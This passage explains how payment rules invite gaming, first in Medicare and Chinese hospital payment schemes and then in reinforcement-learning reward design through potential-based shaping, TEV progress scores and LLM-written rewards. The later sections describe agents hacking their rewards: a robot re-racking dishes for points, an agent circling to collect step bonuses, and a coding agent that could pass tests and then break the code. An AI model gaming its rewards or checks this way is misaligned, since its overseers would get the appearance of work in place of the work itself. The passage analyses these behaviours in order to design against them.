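An earlier study by Hashem El-Serag and colleagues, described in MDedge's *Despite benefits bundling endoscopy not norm*, covered 12,982 Medicare patients who had both procedures within 180 days. About 65% had them on the same day. Another 18% had them within 30 days of each other, and the remaining 17% waited longer, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

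The 35% share done on different days is much higher than the 19% in the later study. One reason may be that a 180-day period includes more unrelated pairs of procedures. Among patients who had both procedures within 30 days, only about 22% had them on different days.

When doctors separated the procedures, the median gap was 26 days, but nearly 30% of the gaps were four days or less, according to The Hospitalist. New symptoms are unlikely to explain such short gaps, but the doctor could have ordered the second procedure because of what the first one showed, or the clinic could have used the next free slot. El-Serag and colleagues found that the pattern persisted after they adjusted for the medical reasons for the procedures, and that it varied considerably by region. They concluded that doctors' discretion probably played a part.

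Doctors who discussed these results at a conference said some surgery centers had almost a standing policy against doing both procedures on one day, MDedge reported. Large institutions also avoided the discount by having two doctors each bill for one procedure on the same day, which spared the patient a second visit. This works because Medicare compares services by the same provider, so procedures can be split between doctors as well as between days.

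The Johns Hopkins researchers calculated that Medicare would have saved only about \$12.5 million if surgery centers and offices had matched the hospital rate in 2017. Splitting the procedures also burdens patients, for example by requiring a second sedation and another day at the clinic. *Adverse events associated with bidirectional endoscopy with midazolam and pethidine* cites a study in which patients who had both procedures on one day needed less sedative and less time to recover, with no increase in adverse events.

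Medicare could extend the discount to any second endoscopy within 30 days. A doctor would then gain much less by moving the procedure to the following week. But the longer window would also cut the fee of a doctor who waited for the first result before deciding on the second procedure and had to prepare and sedate the patient twice. Medicare would need another modifier to exempt that doctor.

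## Does one payment for the whole course of treatment stop it?

A doctor can avoid Medicare's same-day discount on a second endoscopy by doing it the next day. A *bundled payment* covers a longer period. The insurer sets one price for all the services in a defined course of treatment, such as a knee replacement and three months of recovery. Splitting the treatment into more services during that period earns no extra money.

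A single payment covers only a limited period, and each new course of treatment earns a new payment. A hospital can also keep the money it saves by providing less care. In the best American experiment, which covered joint replacements, Medicare's costs fell a little and patients did no worse on the available measures. The evidence from Chinese hospitals that receive one payment per stay is weaker and less reassuring.

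### Paying for the stay or for the recovery too

One common form of bundling pays hospitals per stay. The insurer sorts stays into *diagnosis-related groups* (DRGs) by diagnosis, treatment, age and complications, and sets a price for each group. *From expansion to intelligent governance* (Zhu, 2026), a review of Chinese health insurance reforms, reports that such a system has between 600 and 1,000 groups. For an uncomplicated case of pneumonia, the insurer pays the same amount whether the hospital takes two X-rays or five.

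Paying one price per hospital stay removes the reward for dividing the stay into more tests and treatments. But this is still a flat fee per event, so a hospital can earn it twice by discharging a patient halfway through treatment and admitting her again. A bundled payment for the stay and the recovery prevents this, because it also covers the second stay.

Suppose a treatment costs the hospital \$8,000 in one stay, or \$5,000 per stay if split into two, and the insurer's price is \$10,000. The table shows the hospital's profit.

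| Payment rule | One stay | Two stays, 10 days apart | Two stays, 40 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10,000 per stay | \$2,000 | \$10,000 | \$10,000 |
| \$10,000 per stay, but stays within 30 days count as one | \$2,000 | \$0 | \$10,000 |
| \$10,000 for all care within 90 days | \$2,000 | \$0 | \$0 |

Even under the last rule, two stays 100 days apart would earn \$10,000 again.

### How Medicare builds a bundle

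Medicare's Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement program ran from April 2016 to the end of 2024. *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* (Markovitz, Lahiri and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation for the government, describes its rules. A hip, knee or ankle replacement at a participating hospital starts the bundle, which Medicare calls an "episode of care." The bundle lasts until 90 days after the patient leaves the hospital for home or for a nursing or rehabilitation facility. It includes related hospital care, doctors' services, rehabilitation, home nursing and equipment, but not treatment for unrelated illnesses.

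Medicare still pays everyone involved a fee for each service instead of making one payment. After the end of the year, it compares the total with a *target price*. Medicare pays the hospital a bonus if its patients cost less than the target, and the hospital has to repay some of the difference if they cost more.

Under the bundle, a physical therapist outside the hospital can still earn more by adding sessions, but the hospital now bears the cost, so it has a reason to restrain therapists and other providers. Hospitals have some influence over them because they help plan where patients go after surgery, and the program lets them share their bonuses with doctors and therapists.

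The target price starts from average past spending in the hospital's region. Medicare calculates it separately for patients with and without a hip fracture, and with and without major complications. Since late 2021 it has also adjusted the price for each patient's age, number of chronic conditions and eligibility for Medicaid. Medicare then subtracts up to 3% as its share of the savings.

This discount depends on the hospital's quality, which Medicare judges by its complication rate and a patient survey. The discount is 1.5% for a hospital rated "good" and zero for one rated "excellent". Suppose the regional average is \$21,000 and a hospital's patients cost \$20,500 on average. With an excellent rating, it earns \$500 per patient, and with a good rating, \$185. With a lower rating and the full discount, it owes \$130 per patient. Hospitals with the worst rating can't receive a bonus.

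### What happened to joint replacements

CMS randomly selected 67 of 171 eligible metropolitan areas, giving those with high past spending a better chance, and made the program compulsory there. Hospitals in the selected areas couldn't opt out if they expected to lose money, and the other eligible areas provided a comparison group.

Later changes to the program weakened the experiment. In 2018, CMS made participation voluntary in the 33 areas with lower spending. In late 2021, it dropped the remaining volunteers, along with hospitals that performed few joint replacements or had an official rural status. Hospitals have to apply for that status, so those dropped for having it may differ from the rest in ways the data don't show. Markovitz and colleagues applied the same exclusions to the comparison areas, which left 323 hospitals in the program and 317 outside it. They compared how the two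 groups changed from 2012–2014 to October 2021–December 2023.

Spending fell by an estimated \$975 per patient relative to the comparison hospitals, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025). More than half of this, \$533, came from lower spending on inpatient rehabilitation facilities. The share of patients who went straight to one of these facilities after surgery fell by 3.7 percentage points, or about a quarter.

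The savings came from planned operations, where spending fell by \$1,172, or 4.5%. For patients with a broken hip, hospitals spent about \$1,200 less on rehabilitation facilities but about \$1,400 more on nursing facilities, and the total hardly changed. Hospital staff said in interviews that they had more control over the care of patients whose surgery they could plan.

These estimates are imprecise. For planned operations, the 90% confidence interval for the reduction runs from \$3 to \$2,342. The true effect may be larger than estimated, because about half the comparison hospitals belonged to the same health system as a hospital in the program and may have copied its methods.

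Medicare itself saved about \$112.7 million over the period, or \$1,142 for each of 98,744 patients. Of the savings per patient, \$914 came from lower payments for care and \$228 from hospitals that missed their targets. The estimate of total savings ranges from \$13.8 million to \$211.6 million.

Whether the program reduced splitting is less clear. If providers had been dividing recovery into needlessly many small services, we would expect the program to reduce the number of therapy sessions. Outpatient therapy instead rose by an estimated 0.1 visits per patient, with a range from 0.7 fewer to 1.0 more. Home health visits fell by half a visit, which could easily be chance. Hospitals seem to have saved money mainly by choosing cheaper places for patients to recover.

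### When hospitals can choose whether to join

The joint-replacement program lost money for Medicare in its first five years. Markovitz and colleagues attribute the losses to hospitals that took part voluntarily and to special exemptions during the pandemic. In 2018, CMS let 310 hospitals in the lower-spending areas choose whether to stay in the program, and 75 stayed.

Voluntary participation can cost Medicare money even if no hospital changes how it treats patients. Suppose one hospital's patients cost \$18,000 each, another's cost \$24,000, and the target is \$21,000. If both must take part, Medicare pays the first hospital \$3,000 per patient and collects \$3,000 per patient from the second. If they can choose, only the first has a reason to join, and Medicare pays it \$3,000 per patient even though its costs haven't fallen.

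Medicare's largest recent voluntary program, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement Advanced, ran from 2018 to 2025 and covered medical conditions as well as surgery. According to CMS, an evaluation of its smaller predecessor, which ran from 2013 to 2018, suggested that bundles might reduce payments without harming quality. *Advanced Bundled Payment Model Reduced Medicare Episode Payments*, an article in the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence, reported that spending fell by \$743 per bundle, or 2.7%, in the later program's first 15 months, with a larger reduction of 4.5% for surgery.

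But Medicare paid out more in bonuses than it saved. CMS puts Medicare's net losses at \$66 million and \$114 million for two successive periods up to the end of 2020. Participants could at first pick individual conditions and procedures, so a hospital could join for heart failure but not for pneumonia. From 2021 they had to accept broader groups, and Medicare adjusted target prices afterward for actual spending trends, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How Can Bundled Payments Be Incorporated Into ACOs?*. The program saved \$465 million in 2021.

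The stricter terms also led participants to leave. Their number fell in 2021, and about a third of those remaining dropped out before 2022, according to *TEAM Strategy*, the consulting firm PYA's summary of the evaluation for 2022.

Researchers disagree about whether the program saved money. CMS's figures for 2018 to 2021 add up to a net gain of \$285 million. A *Health Affairs* study found a net loss of \$171 million for the same years, according to Health Capital's *Study Questions Sustainability of Voluntary Bundled Payments*. The study looked at hospitals, while CMS's figures also include groups of doctors, which may explain part of the difference. Both found that spending on care fell, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the reduction Medicare paid out in bonuses.

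CMS has since returned to mandatory programs. The Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) started in January 2026 and covers five kinds of surgery, according to CMS's *Innovation Insight* (2025). It is still in its first year, so we don't yet know from it whether the results for joint replacements extend to other operations. CMS expected to publish the final evaluation of the joint-replacement program, covering 2024, in late 2026.

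In July 2026, CMS also approved a nationwide version of the joint-replacement program, as the nursing-home association AHCA/NCAL reported in *CMS Finalizes Nationwide Expansion of Joint Replacement Bundled Payment Model*. Most acute care hospitals will have to take part from January 2028, and CMS expects to save about \$725 million over five years, according to NAACOS's *The Road Ahead* (2026). By law, CMS can expand a trial program only if it expects the expansion either to reduce spending without reducing quality or to improve quality without raising spending, and only if its chief actuary certifies that net spending won't rise.

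### Pushing care past day 90

A hospital can make a bundle look cheaper by moving services to just after it ends. If a patient needs a \$2,000 course of therapy on day 85, delaying it by a week keeps the \$2,000 out of the hospital's total.

Markovitz and colleagues looked for this by measuring Medicare's spending in the 30 days after the bundle.

| Patients | Change in spending, days 91–120 | 90% confidence interval |
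|---|---|---|
| Planned operations | +\$1 | −\$49 to +\$51 |
| Hip fractures | +\$411 | +\$153 to +\$669 |

The increase for hip fractures was 12% of what Medicare had previously spent in those 30 days. The timing doesn't fit with hospitals delaying care. If they were, patients' use of rehabilitation and nursing care should have jumped shortly after day 90, and it didn't.

A more likely explanation is that these patients were already in nursing facilities. On day 90, 7.4% of hip fracture patients from hospitals in the program were in a nursing facility, compared with 5.5% from comparison hospitals. Before the program, the shares were 11.0% and 11.8%. Hospitals in the program had begun sending more fracture patients to nursing facilities instead of rehabilitation facilities, and some of those patients were still there when the bundle ended. The result for planned operations also supports this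 explanation, because hospitals had more control over those patients and should have found it easier to delay their care.

The hospital still didn't have to pay the extra \$411, whether or not anyone meant to move it. Looking only at the 90 days would therefore overstate any savings on hip fractures. A 30-day check would also miss services that doctors postponed for six months.

Joint replacements at independent surgery centers don't trigger the bundle, so surgeons could avoid it by operating there. These centers performed roughly one in ten knee replacements by 2022 and 2023. Their share was slightly lower in the program's areas than elsewhere, and the difference could be chance, so there is no sign that surgeons did this.

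### Two hospital stays instead of one

In October 2019, a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Qingyang, Gansu province, switched from fee-for-service to payment per stay. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do the diagnosis-related group payment reforms have a negative impact?*, compared it with a hospital in Tianshui that kept fee-for-service. Their data covered about 200,000 stays between June 2016 and June 2022. After the switch, the cost of a stay fell by 6.5% relative to the comparison hospital, but patients had more stays.

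The size of the increase is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 17.5%, but their estimate is 0.175 extra stays per patient per year. That is an increase of about 10.6% over the 1.652 stays that patients in Qingyang averaged before the switch. The effect looks smaller in the simple averages.

| Stays per patient per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qingyang (payment per stay) | 1.652 | 1.809 | +0.157 |
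| Tianshui (fee-for-service) | 1.041 | 1.116 | +0.075 |

The number rose by 0.082 more in Qingyang than in Tianshui, about 5% of the earlier level. The estimate that adjusts for patients' age, insurance and other characteristics is 0.175, but it uses fewer than half the records.

The difference determines whether the total bill rises or falls. If patients have 10.6% more stays and each costs 6.5% less, their hospital care costs about 3% more per year. If they have 5% more stays, it costs about 2% less. So the study doesn't show whether payment per stay saved money.

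Wang and colleagues conclude that the hospital was breaking up stays to collect more payments. This is plausible, but they counted all of a patient's stays in a year, whatever the reason, so a second stay could have been for a new illness. With only one hospital on each side, any other change at either one would look like an effect of the payment system. The pandemic also began a few months after the switch, and although the researchers adjusted for it, it may have affected the two cities differently. They showed that costs at the two hospitals had followed similar trends before the switch, but they didn't show this for the number of stays, which already differed widely between the hospitals.

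A study from Hubei province suggests another reason for extra stays. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnosis-Intervention Packet (DIP) reforms on inpatient services for low-income populations*, examined 1.17 million hospital stays by low-income patients in one city between 2019 and 2023. From 2021, the city phased in DIP, a different payment system in which each stay earns points according to the diagnosis and treatment. The share of patients who returned to the hospital within 30 days had been falling before the reform but rose from 13.4% in 2021 to 17.4% in 2023.

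Shen and colleagues attribute the rise at mid-level hospitals to shorter, incomplete stays. In their account, hospitals kept costs down by sending patients home too early, and some had to come back. If so, this is closer to repeating than to splitting, because the hospital let a result lapse and then earned a second payment for restoring it. This could happen even if the hospital didn't plan the second stay.

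However, the figures don't fit this explanation very well. Before the reform, stays at mid-level hospitals were getting shorter by about 0.14 days per month. In 2021, when readmissions at these hospitals started to rise, stays were shortening by only about 0.02 days per month. The number of stays in the records also fell from 310,747 in 2021 to 153,410 in 2022, and the patients' average age rose from 56 to 62. Older patients may need to return more often under any payment system, and the study has no comparison city to help separate the effect of age from that of the reform.

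Shen and colleagues give different explanations for other hospitals. Large hospitals treat many cancer patients, who need repeated admissions for chemotherapy, and the reform may have helped more of them afford the full treatment, though Shen and colleagues don't rule out that these hospitals were splitting treatments. At small hospitals, patients paid so little themselves that they may have become more willing to go to the hospital for minor problems.

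Extra stays don't always follow such a reform. *The effects of the diagnosis-intervention packet payment reform in China* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.3 million stays in Guangzhou, in southern China, which introduced DIP in 2018. The share of stays that led to a readmission within 30 days fell from 5.37% in the year before the reform to 4.61% afterward. This study also lacks a comparison city, and its patients were on average seven years younger after the reform, which could have hidden an increase.

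### Points from a shared budget

Under DIP, hospitals learn the value of a point only at the end of the year, when the insurer divides a regional budget by the total number of points. A hospital that splits stays therefore takes money from the others. Suppose ten hospitals each earn 1,000 points and share 10 million yuan, so each gets 1 million. If one of them splits enough stays to earn 1,200 points, a point is worth about 980 yuan instead of 1,000. That hospital gets 1.18 million yuan, and the others get 0.98 million each. If all ten do the same, each gets 1 million again but has extra admissions to pay for.

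The shared budget protects the insurer, but each hospital still gains by splitting, whatever the others do. Zhu describes this as a common-pool problem, like overfishing.

Guangzhou's rules partly discourage splitting. A hospital earns the standard number of points for a stay that costs between half and twice the historical average for its group, and the insurer adjusts the points for stays outside that range. Suppose the average is 10,000 yuan. A hospital that splits a treatment into two stays costing 6,000 yuan each earns full points for both. If it makes three stays costing 4,000 yuan each, the insurer adjusts the points for all three. The rule therefore makes very small stays less attractive, but hospitals can still gain by dividing a treatment in two.

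### Merging stays or refusing to pay for them

A more direct remedy is to treat a quick readmission as part of the first stay. Shen and colleagues have an untested proposal for large hospitals to combine the bills for planned readmissions within six months. The hospital would then receive one payment instead of six for a cancer patient who comes in for six rounds of chemotherapy. That payment would have to reflect the expected number of rounds, or the hospital would lose money on patients who need many.

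An insurer could also refuse to pay for any second stay within, say, 30 days. This would discourage splitting and premature discharge. But some patients relapse despite good care, and the hospital would have to treat them at its own expense, try to send them elsewhere or delay readmitting them until day 31. The rule would be hardest on hospitals with many poor patients, who, as Shen and colleagues point out, are more likely to need readmission.

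The American joint-replacement program offers a limited test of merging, because a readmission within the 90 days adds to the hospital's costs but not to its target price. Unplanned readmissions fell by an estimated 0.39 percentage points relative to the comparison hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about deliberate splitting, though, because a surgeon can't easily divide a knee replacement into two operations.

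### Doing too little

A provider paid fee-for-service loses income by leaving out a useful service, but a hospital paid by the bundle benefits from leaving it out unless the patient develops a costly problem before the bundle ends. If a hospital skips \$2,000 of rehabilitation and the patient's knee is still stiff a year later, the hospital gains financially. A bundle differs from an outcome reward because most of the price doesn't depend on how well the patient recovers. Medicare's quality ratings affect at most 3% of the target price, or \$630 on a price of \$21,000.

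There's little sign that American hospitals gave their joint-replacement patients worse care. The table shows changes relative to the comparison hospitals.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmissions | −0.39 | −0.94 to +0.15 |
| Emergency department visits | +0.20 | −0.49 to +0.88 |
| Deaths | −0.06 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Complications | −0.20 | −0.50 to +0.10 |

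These results make a large increase in serious harm unlikely. They are weaker evidence about pain or difficulty walking, which bills don't record. Markovitz and colleagues report that in patient surveys, hip fracture patients in the two groups rated their care similarly, and those from hospitals in the program did better on some measures of everyday functioning shortly after the bundle ended.

In Qingyang, the cost of nursing per stay fell by 26.2% relative to Tianshui. The hospital also moved away from traditional therapies, which take more staff time and bring no extra payment. The study has no data on patients' recovery, so it doesn't show whether the hospital cut unnecessary care or care that patients needed.

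### Choosing easy patients

A fixed price also makes some patients more profitable than others. With a target of \$21,000, a healthy 66-year-old who costs \$15,000 earns the hospital \$6,000, and a frail patient who costs \$30,000 loses it \$9,000. The hospital could gain by avoiding frail patients or by operating on more healthy ones, including some who don't need surgery yet. Adjusting the target for age and illness reduces this incentive, but only for differences the adjustment captures.

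Zhu's review describes both kinds of behavior in China. In one experiment, fixed overall budgets reduced costs per admission but also led hospitals to refuse severely ill patients and split stays. A study of cities with DIP found that hospitals favored patients whose treatment was likely to cost less than their points were worth. Another found that hospital stays of little medical value increased.

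In the American program, Markovitz and colleagues counted all Medicare patients living in the selected areas, wherever they had surgery, so that moving patients between hospitals wouldn't look like a change in the total. Planned joint replacements rose by an estimated 48 per 100,000 people per year relative to the comparison areas, to 1,404. The evaluators call this increase small, and it isn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to 102 extra operations, an increase of almost 8%. The evaluators say Medicare would still have saved money even if the whole measured increase consisted of unnecessary operations at hospitals in the program, but those patients would have had surgery they didn't need.

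The evaluators also checked whether hospitals avoided patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, who tend to be poorer and sicker. Operations on these patients rose by 47 per 100,000, almost the same as the 44 for everyone else. This is good evidence that hospitals didn't avoid poor patients as a group, but they could still have avoided the frailest among them.

Hospitals that serve many such patients still did badly. Of the 32 hospitals that owed Medicare the most per patient in 2023, 27 were safety-net hospitals, which treat a large share of low-income patients. They had more patients with broken hips, whose surgery can't be planned in advance, and staff said some patients had no stable housing or no one to care for them at home. The target price didn't account for housing or family support, so these hospitals could owe money because of whom they treated. CMS says TEAM gives safety-net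 hospitals more protection.

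## Can reward be tied to the state reached instead of the steps taken?

A bundled payment hardly depends on how well the patient recovers, partly because bills don't record recovery. The designer of a reward in reinforcement learning often has better information, because a program can count the dishes in a rack or run the tests on a piece of code after every action. The designer can then reward changes in the result, regardless of how many actions produced them.

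The standard way to do this is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analyzed in their 1999 paper. "Shaping" means adding extra rewards to guide learning. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns each state a number that is higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$

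Progress then earns a reward, and undoing it takes the reward back.

### Repairing the dish rack

The robot at the dish rack could earn points forever by removing and replacing the same dish. A designer can fix this by dropping the point per dish, keeping the bonus $B$ for filling the rack, and using the number of dishes in the rack as the potential. With $\gamma = 0.9$, placing the fourth dish then earns $0.9 \times 4 - 3 = 0.6$, and removing it earns $0.9 \times 3 - 4 = -1.3$.

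If the robot has four dishes in the rack, removes one and puts it back, it gets

$(0.9 \times 3 - 4) + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 4 - 3) = -0.76.$

Every other two-step path from four dishes back to four has the same total. A robot that waits for both steps, for example, loses 0.4 at each step, which comes to −0.76 after discounting.

To see whether the detour pays, we have to add what happens next. Placing the fifth dish ends the run, and the potential counts as zero at the end of a run (the reason comes below), so this step pays $B - 4$. A robot that first makes the detour gets

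$-0.76 + 0.81 \times (B - 4) = 0.81B - 4.$

The detour therefore only delays the bonus by two steps, which reduces its value by 19%. Under the old reward, finishing was the better choice only if $B$ was more than about 3.74, but now any positive bonus is enough. With a bonus of 3, for example, finishing at once is worth −1 and never finishing is worth −4.

The same method stops the bicycle from riding in loops. A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues uses a simplified version with four positions in a row. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. Adding 3 points for each move in the right direction means a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. A round trip then earns 1 point, and without discounting the bicycle can earn more than 100 by repeating it. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step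 forward still earns 2 points, but a step back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, just as it did without the reward for progress.

### Why the steps cancel

Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0,$

where $\Phi_t$ is the potential after step $t$. Each potential in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case for a run of $N$ steps:

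$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum depends only on the two end points and not on the route between them. The number of steps matters only through the discount $\gamma^N$, which has no effect when $\gamma = 1$. The Delta repair for step scores relies on the same kind of cancellation.

An agent therefore gains nothing by splitting one improvement into ten smaller ones, since the ten changes in potential add up to the same total. A useless step doesn't change the potential, and an agent that undoes its work and repeats it loses the first reward before it earns the second. Shaping removes the reward for useless steps, but with $\gamma = 1$ it doesn't penalize them. If the designer also wants short runs, the ordinary reward has to include a penalty for each step.

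### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. In finite runs where the potential is zero at the end, the extra rewards always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Subtracting the same number from every policy's total leaves their ranking unchanged. For the same reason, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

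They also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe in general. A designer who knows nothing more about the task can't rule out that a different form will make a worse policy optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition that when $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, because otherwise the agent may have a reason to go around the loop.

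The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the shaping term use the same discount factor as the return. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must also eventually reach the end of a run. The potential must be zero wherever a run stops, which is the condition designers most easily overlook.

Grześ uses a task with two possible endings to show what can go wrong. The first ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a potential of 0 and can reach either in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it receives $0.9 \times 1000 = 900$ for the first ending and $100 + 0.9 \times 10 = 109$ for the second, so it picks the first, which has a reward of 0. If both endings have a potential of zero, the agent receives 0 for the first and 100 for the second, matching the original rewards.

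Setting the final potential to zero works because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels everything the agent has collected for progress. Leaving out that last shaping reward isn't enough, because the same gap in potential could arise one step earlier. The final potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the run. If the dish robot runs out of time with four dishes in the rack, the shaping reward on its last step has to cancel the credit for all four.

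Yi and Song prove a version of the theorem for language-model agents with a limited number of steps, but they set the potential to zero in all their experiments.

### Does it help in practice?

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. To speed up training, Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential close to the highest return the agent can still earn from each state. If the potential equaled that return exactly, the immediate reward would show which action is best. In one test, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The estimate can be rough because errors in it don't change the best policy.

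In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues worked on a harder problem, training a simulated humanoid robot to run. They gave it extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at the right height and holding its joints in sensible positions. They compared rewarding these qualities at every step with rewarding only improvements in them. Rewarding only improvements sped up learning just marginally, but the results were much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards, which makes that size easier for the designer to choose.

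Jeon and colleagues also deliberately broke one of the theorem's conditions. Training was unstable when they discounted the potential, so they set $\gamma = 1$ in the shaping term while keeping 0.99 for the return. The robot then gets an extra $(1 - 0.99)\,\Phi(s')$ at each step, or 1% of the potential of the state it just reached. This slightly rewards staying in good states, which is harmless for a robot that is supposed to keep running. For the dish robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, the same change would give a small net reward for placing a dish and removing it again, since the discounted rewards for the two steps would add up to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

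### Paying for the final workspace

Applying the theorem strictly has a drawback for tasks that agents rarely complete. If the final potential is zero, an agent that fails after doing 90% of the work gets the same total reward as one that does nothing, although the extra rewards still guide learning within a run.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, decided to keep the final potential. They train language models on long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail records into a clean database. The potential $\Phi$ is a progress score between 0 and 1 for the *workspace*, the files the agent has produced so far. It starts at 0, and after each turn the agent gets a quarter of the change in the score. With $\gamma = 1$, the changes add up to the final score, so the reward for the whole run is

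$(\text{1 if the run passes, otherwise 0}) + 0.25 \times \Phi(s_T),$

where $s_T$ is the final workspace. To pass, the agent must submit its work, and a separate program must accept it.

Two agents that submit identical files get the same reward, even if one wrote them in five commands and the other in fifty. An agent that overwrites a correct table with a corrupted one loses the points it earned for that table. TEV rewards the whole and then its parts again, but the second reward is capped at 0.25, so the agent can't increase it by dividing the work into more parts.

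### How TEV measures progress

Hu and colleagues can measure progress exactly because they construct each task backward from its solution. A program generates a complete, correct dataset, then damages it, for instance by duplicating some entries and deleting others, and records the changes. The agent receives the damaged files. The scorer has the originals, so it can check any part of the agent's work without relying on a person or another model.

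In one example from the same pipeline, a packet of company filings gives the year-end cash balance as 239, 243 and 246 million dollars in different places. The program inserted the wrong figures, so the correct one, 246 million, is known.

The score is a weighted sum over checkpoints, usually about eight per task. For the retail database, they include readable files, correct tables of sales and correct totals. Each checkpoint can earn partial credit, but never more than the weakest checkpoint it depends on. If the links between tables are 90% correct but the sales table they rely on is half correct, the links get 50% credit. Totals computed from a completely wrong sales table earn nothing, so an agent can't collect points for easy later steps while skipping hard earlier ones.

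Before using a task, Hu and colleagues check that the score rises as a reference solution progresses and falls when they damage finished work. They also try 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or looking for the hidden answers, and each must score zero.

### What keeping the final score changes

Hu and colleagues keep the final score because they train by comparing runs of the same task, as GRPO does. If every run in a group fails and failed runs get no reward, there is no difference between them to learn from. With eight runs per task, this happens in 66% of groups if each run has a 5% chance of passing, and in 92% if the chance is 1%. In a test with 24 groups of eight runs on the retail task, no run earned the reward for passing, but the progress scores differed within every group.

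However, the policy-invariance theorem no longer applies. Since the progress score is 1 only for a workspace that the checking program would accept, a run that passes earns 1.25 and a run that fails earns at most 0.25. Giving up a pass for partial progress therefore always lowers a run's reward. But training compares policies by their average reward, and a policy that passes less often can have the higher average. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and reaches an average score of 0.9 when it fails, while another passes 20% of the time but reaches only 0.1 when it fails. Their average rewards are about 0.33 and 0.27, so training would favor the first policy, even though it passes half as often.

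Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only if the two pass rates are less than 20 percentage points apart. On tasks where most models pass less than 20% of the time, the proof doesn't rule out reversals among those models. Their better argument is that they report pass rates, so a serious distortion would show up in the results.

Training an open model with 27 billion parameters on 1,170 of these tasks raised its pass rates on two difficult benchmarks. On 18 computing and math tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks written by experts, the share of runs it passed rose from 12% to 16%. With five tries per task, it solved five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three, which matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its pass rate rose from 4% to 10%.

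These gains come from the new tasks and the new reward together. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards.

| Reward during training | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five tries | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Passing, plus the progress score at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
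| Passing, plus changes in the progress score | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Adding information about progress helped, and it nearly halved the computing time per step because training no longer had to discard and replace so many groups. The evidence for rewarding changes in the score instead of the score itself is weak, since the difference was only one solved task. The model that received the progress score at every turn produced longer runs, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. That would be expected if an agent can earn 0.8 repeatedly by staying in a workspace that scores 0.8. But this version also credited each turn with only its own reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

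### Paying for each milestone once

A simpler way to prevent repetition is to pay for each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it. The table compares this with the other rewards for the dish robot, starting from an empty rack, with $\gamma = 1$ and leaving out the finishing bonus.

| Reward | Fills the rack | Removes and replaces one dish along the way | Racks four dishes, then takes them all out |
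|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per dish placed | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 point the first time the rack holds one dish, two dishes, and so on | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Change in the number of dishes, final score kept | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Change in the number of dishes, final potential set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-time milestones stop the robot from earning points repeatedly for the same step, but it keeps its 4 points even if it then empties the rack. Similarly, a coding agent with a milestone for passing the tests could pass them, then break the code again without losing any reward.

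Milestones are common in rewards that language models write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) studied such rewards in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the reward as a short program with a memory that lasts for the whole run, so the program could give a bonus for the key once and not again.

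The model didn't always do this. One of its programs gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles. Its total reward was high, but it reached the goal in only about 5% of its runs.

A one-time bonus would have prevented this, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which path the agent prefers. Their point is theoretical and they don't test it, but a constructed example shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent can reach the goal through an open side door on its fifth step, or pick up a key on its second step and reach the goal through a locked door on its eighth. The goal is worth 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without a bonus, the side door is worth about 0.66 and the longer route about 0.48. A one-time bonus of 0.5 for the key adds 0.45 to the longer route, raising it to about 0.93, so the agent takes the detour even though it can collect the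 bonus only once. If holding the key instead has a potential of 0.5, and the potential is zero at the end, the bonus cancels out and the side door remains the better choice.

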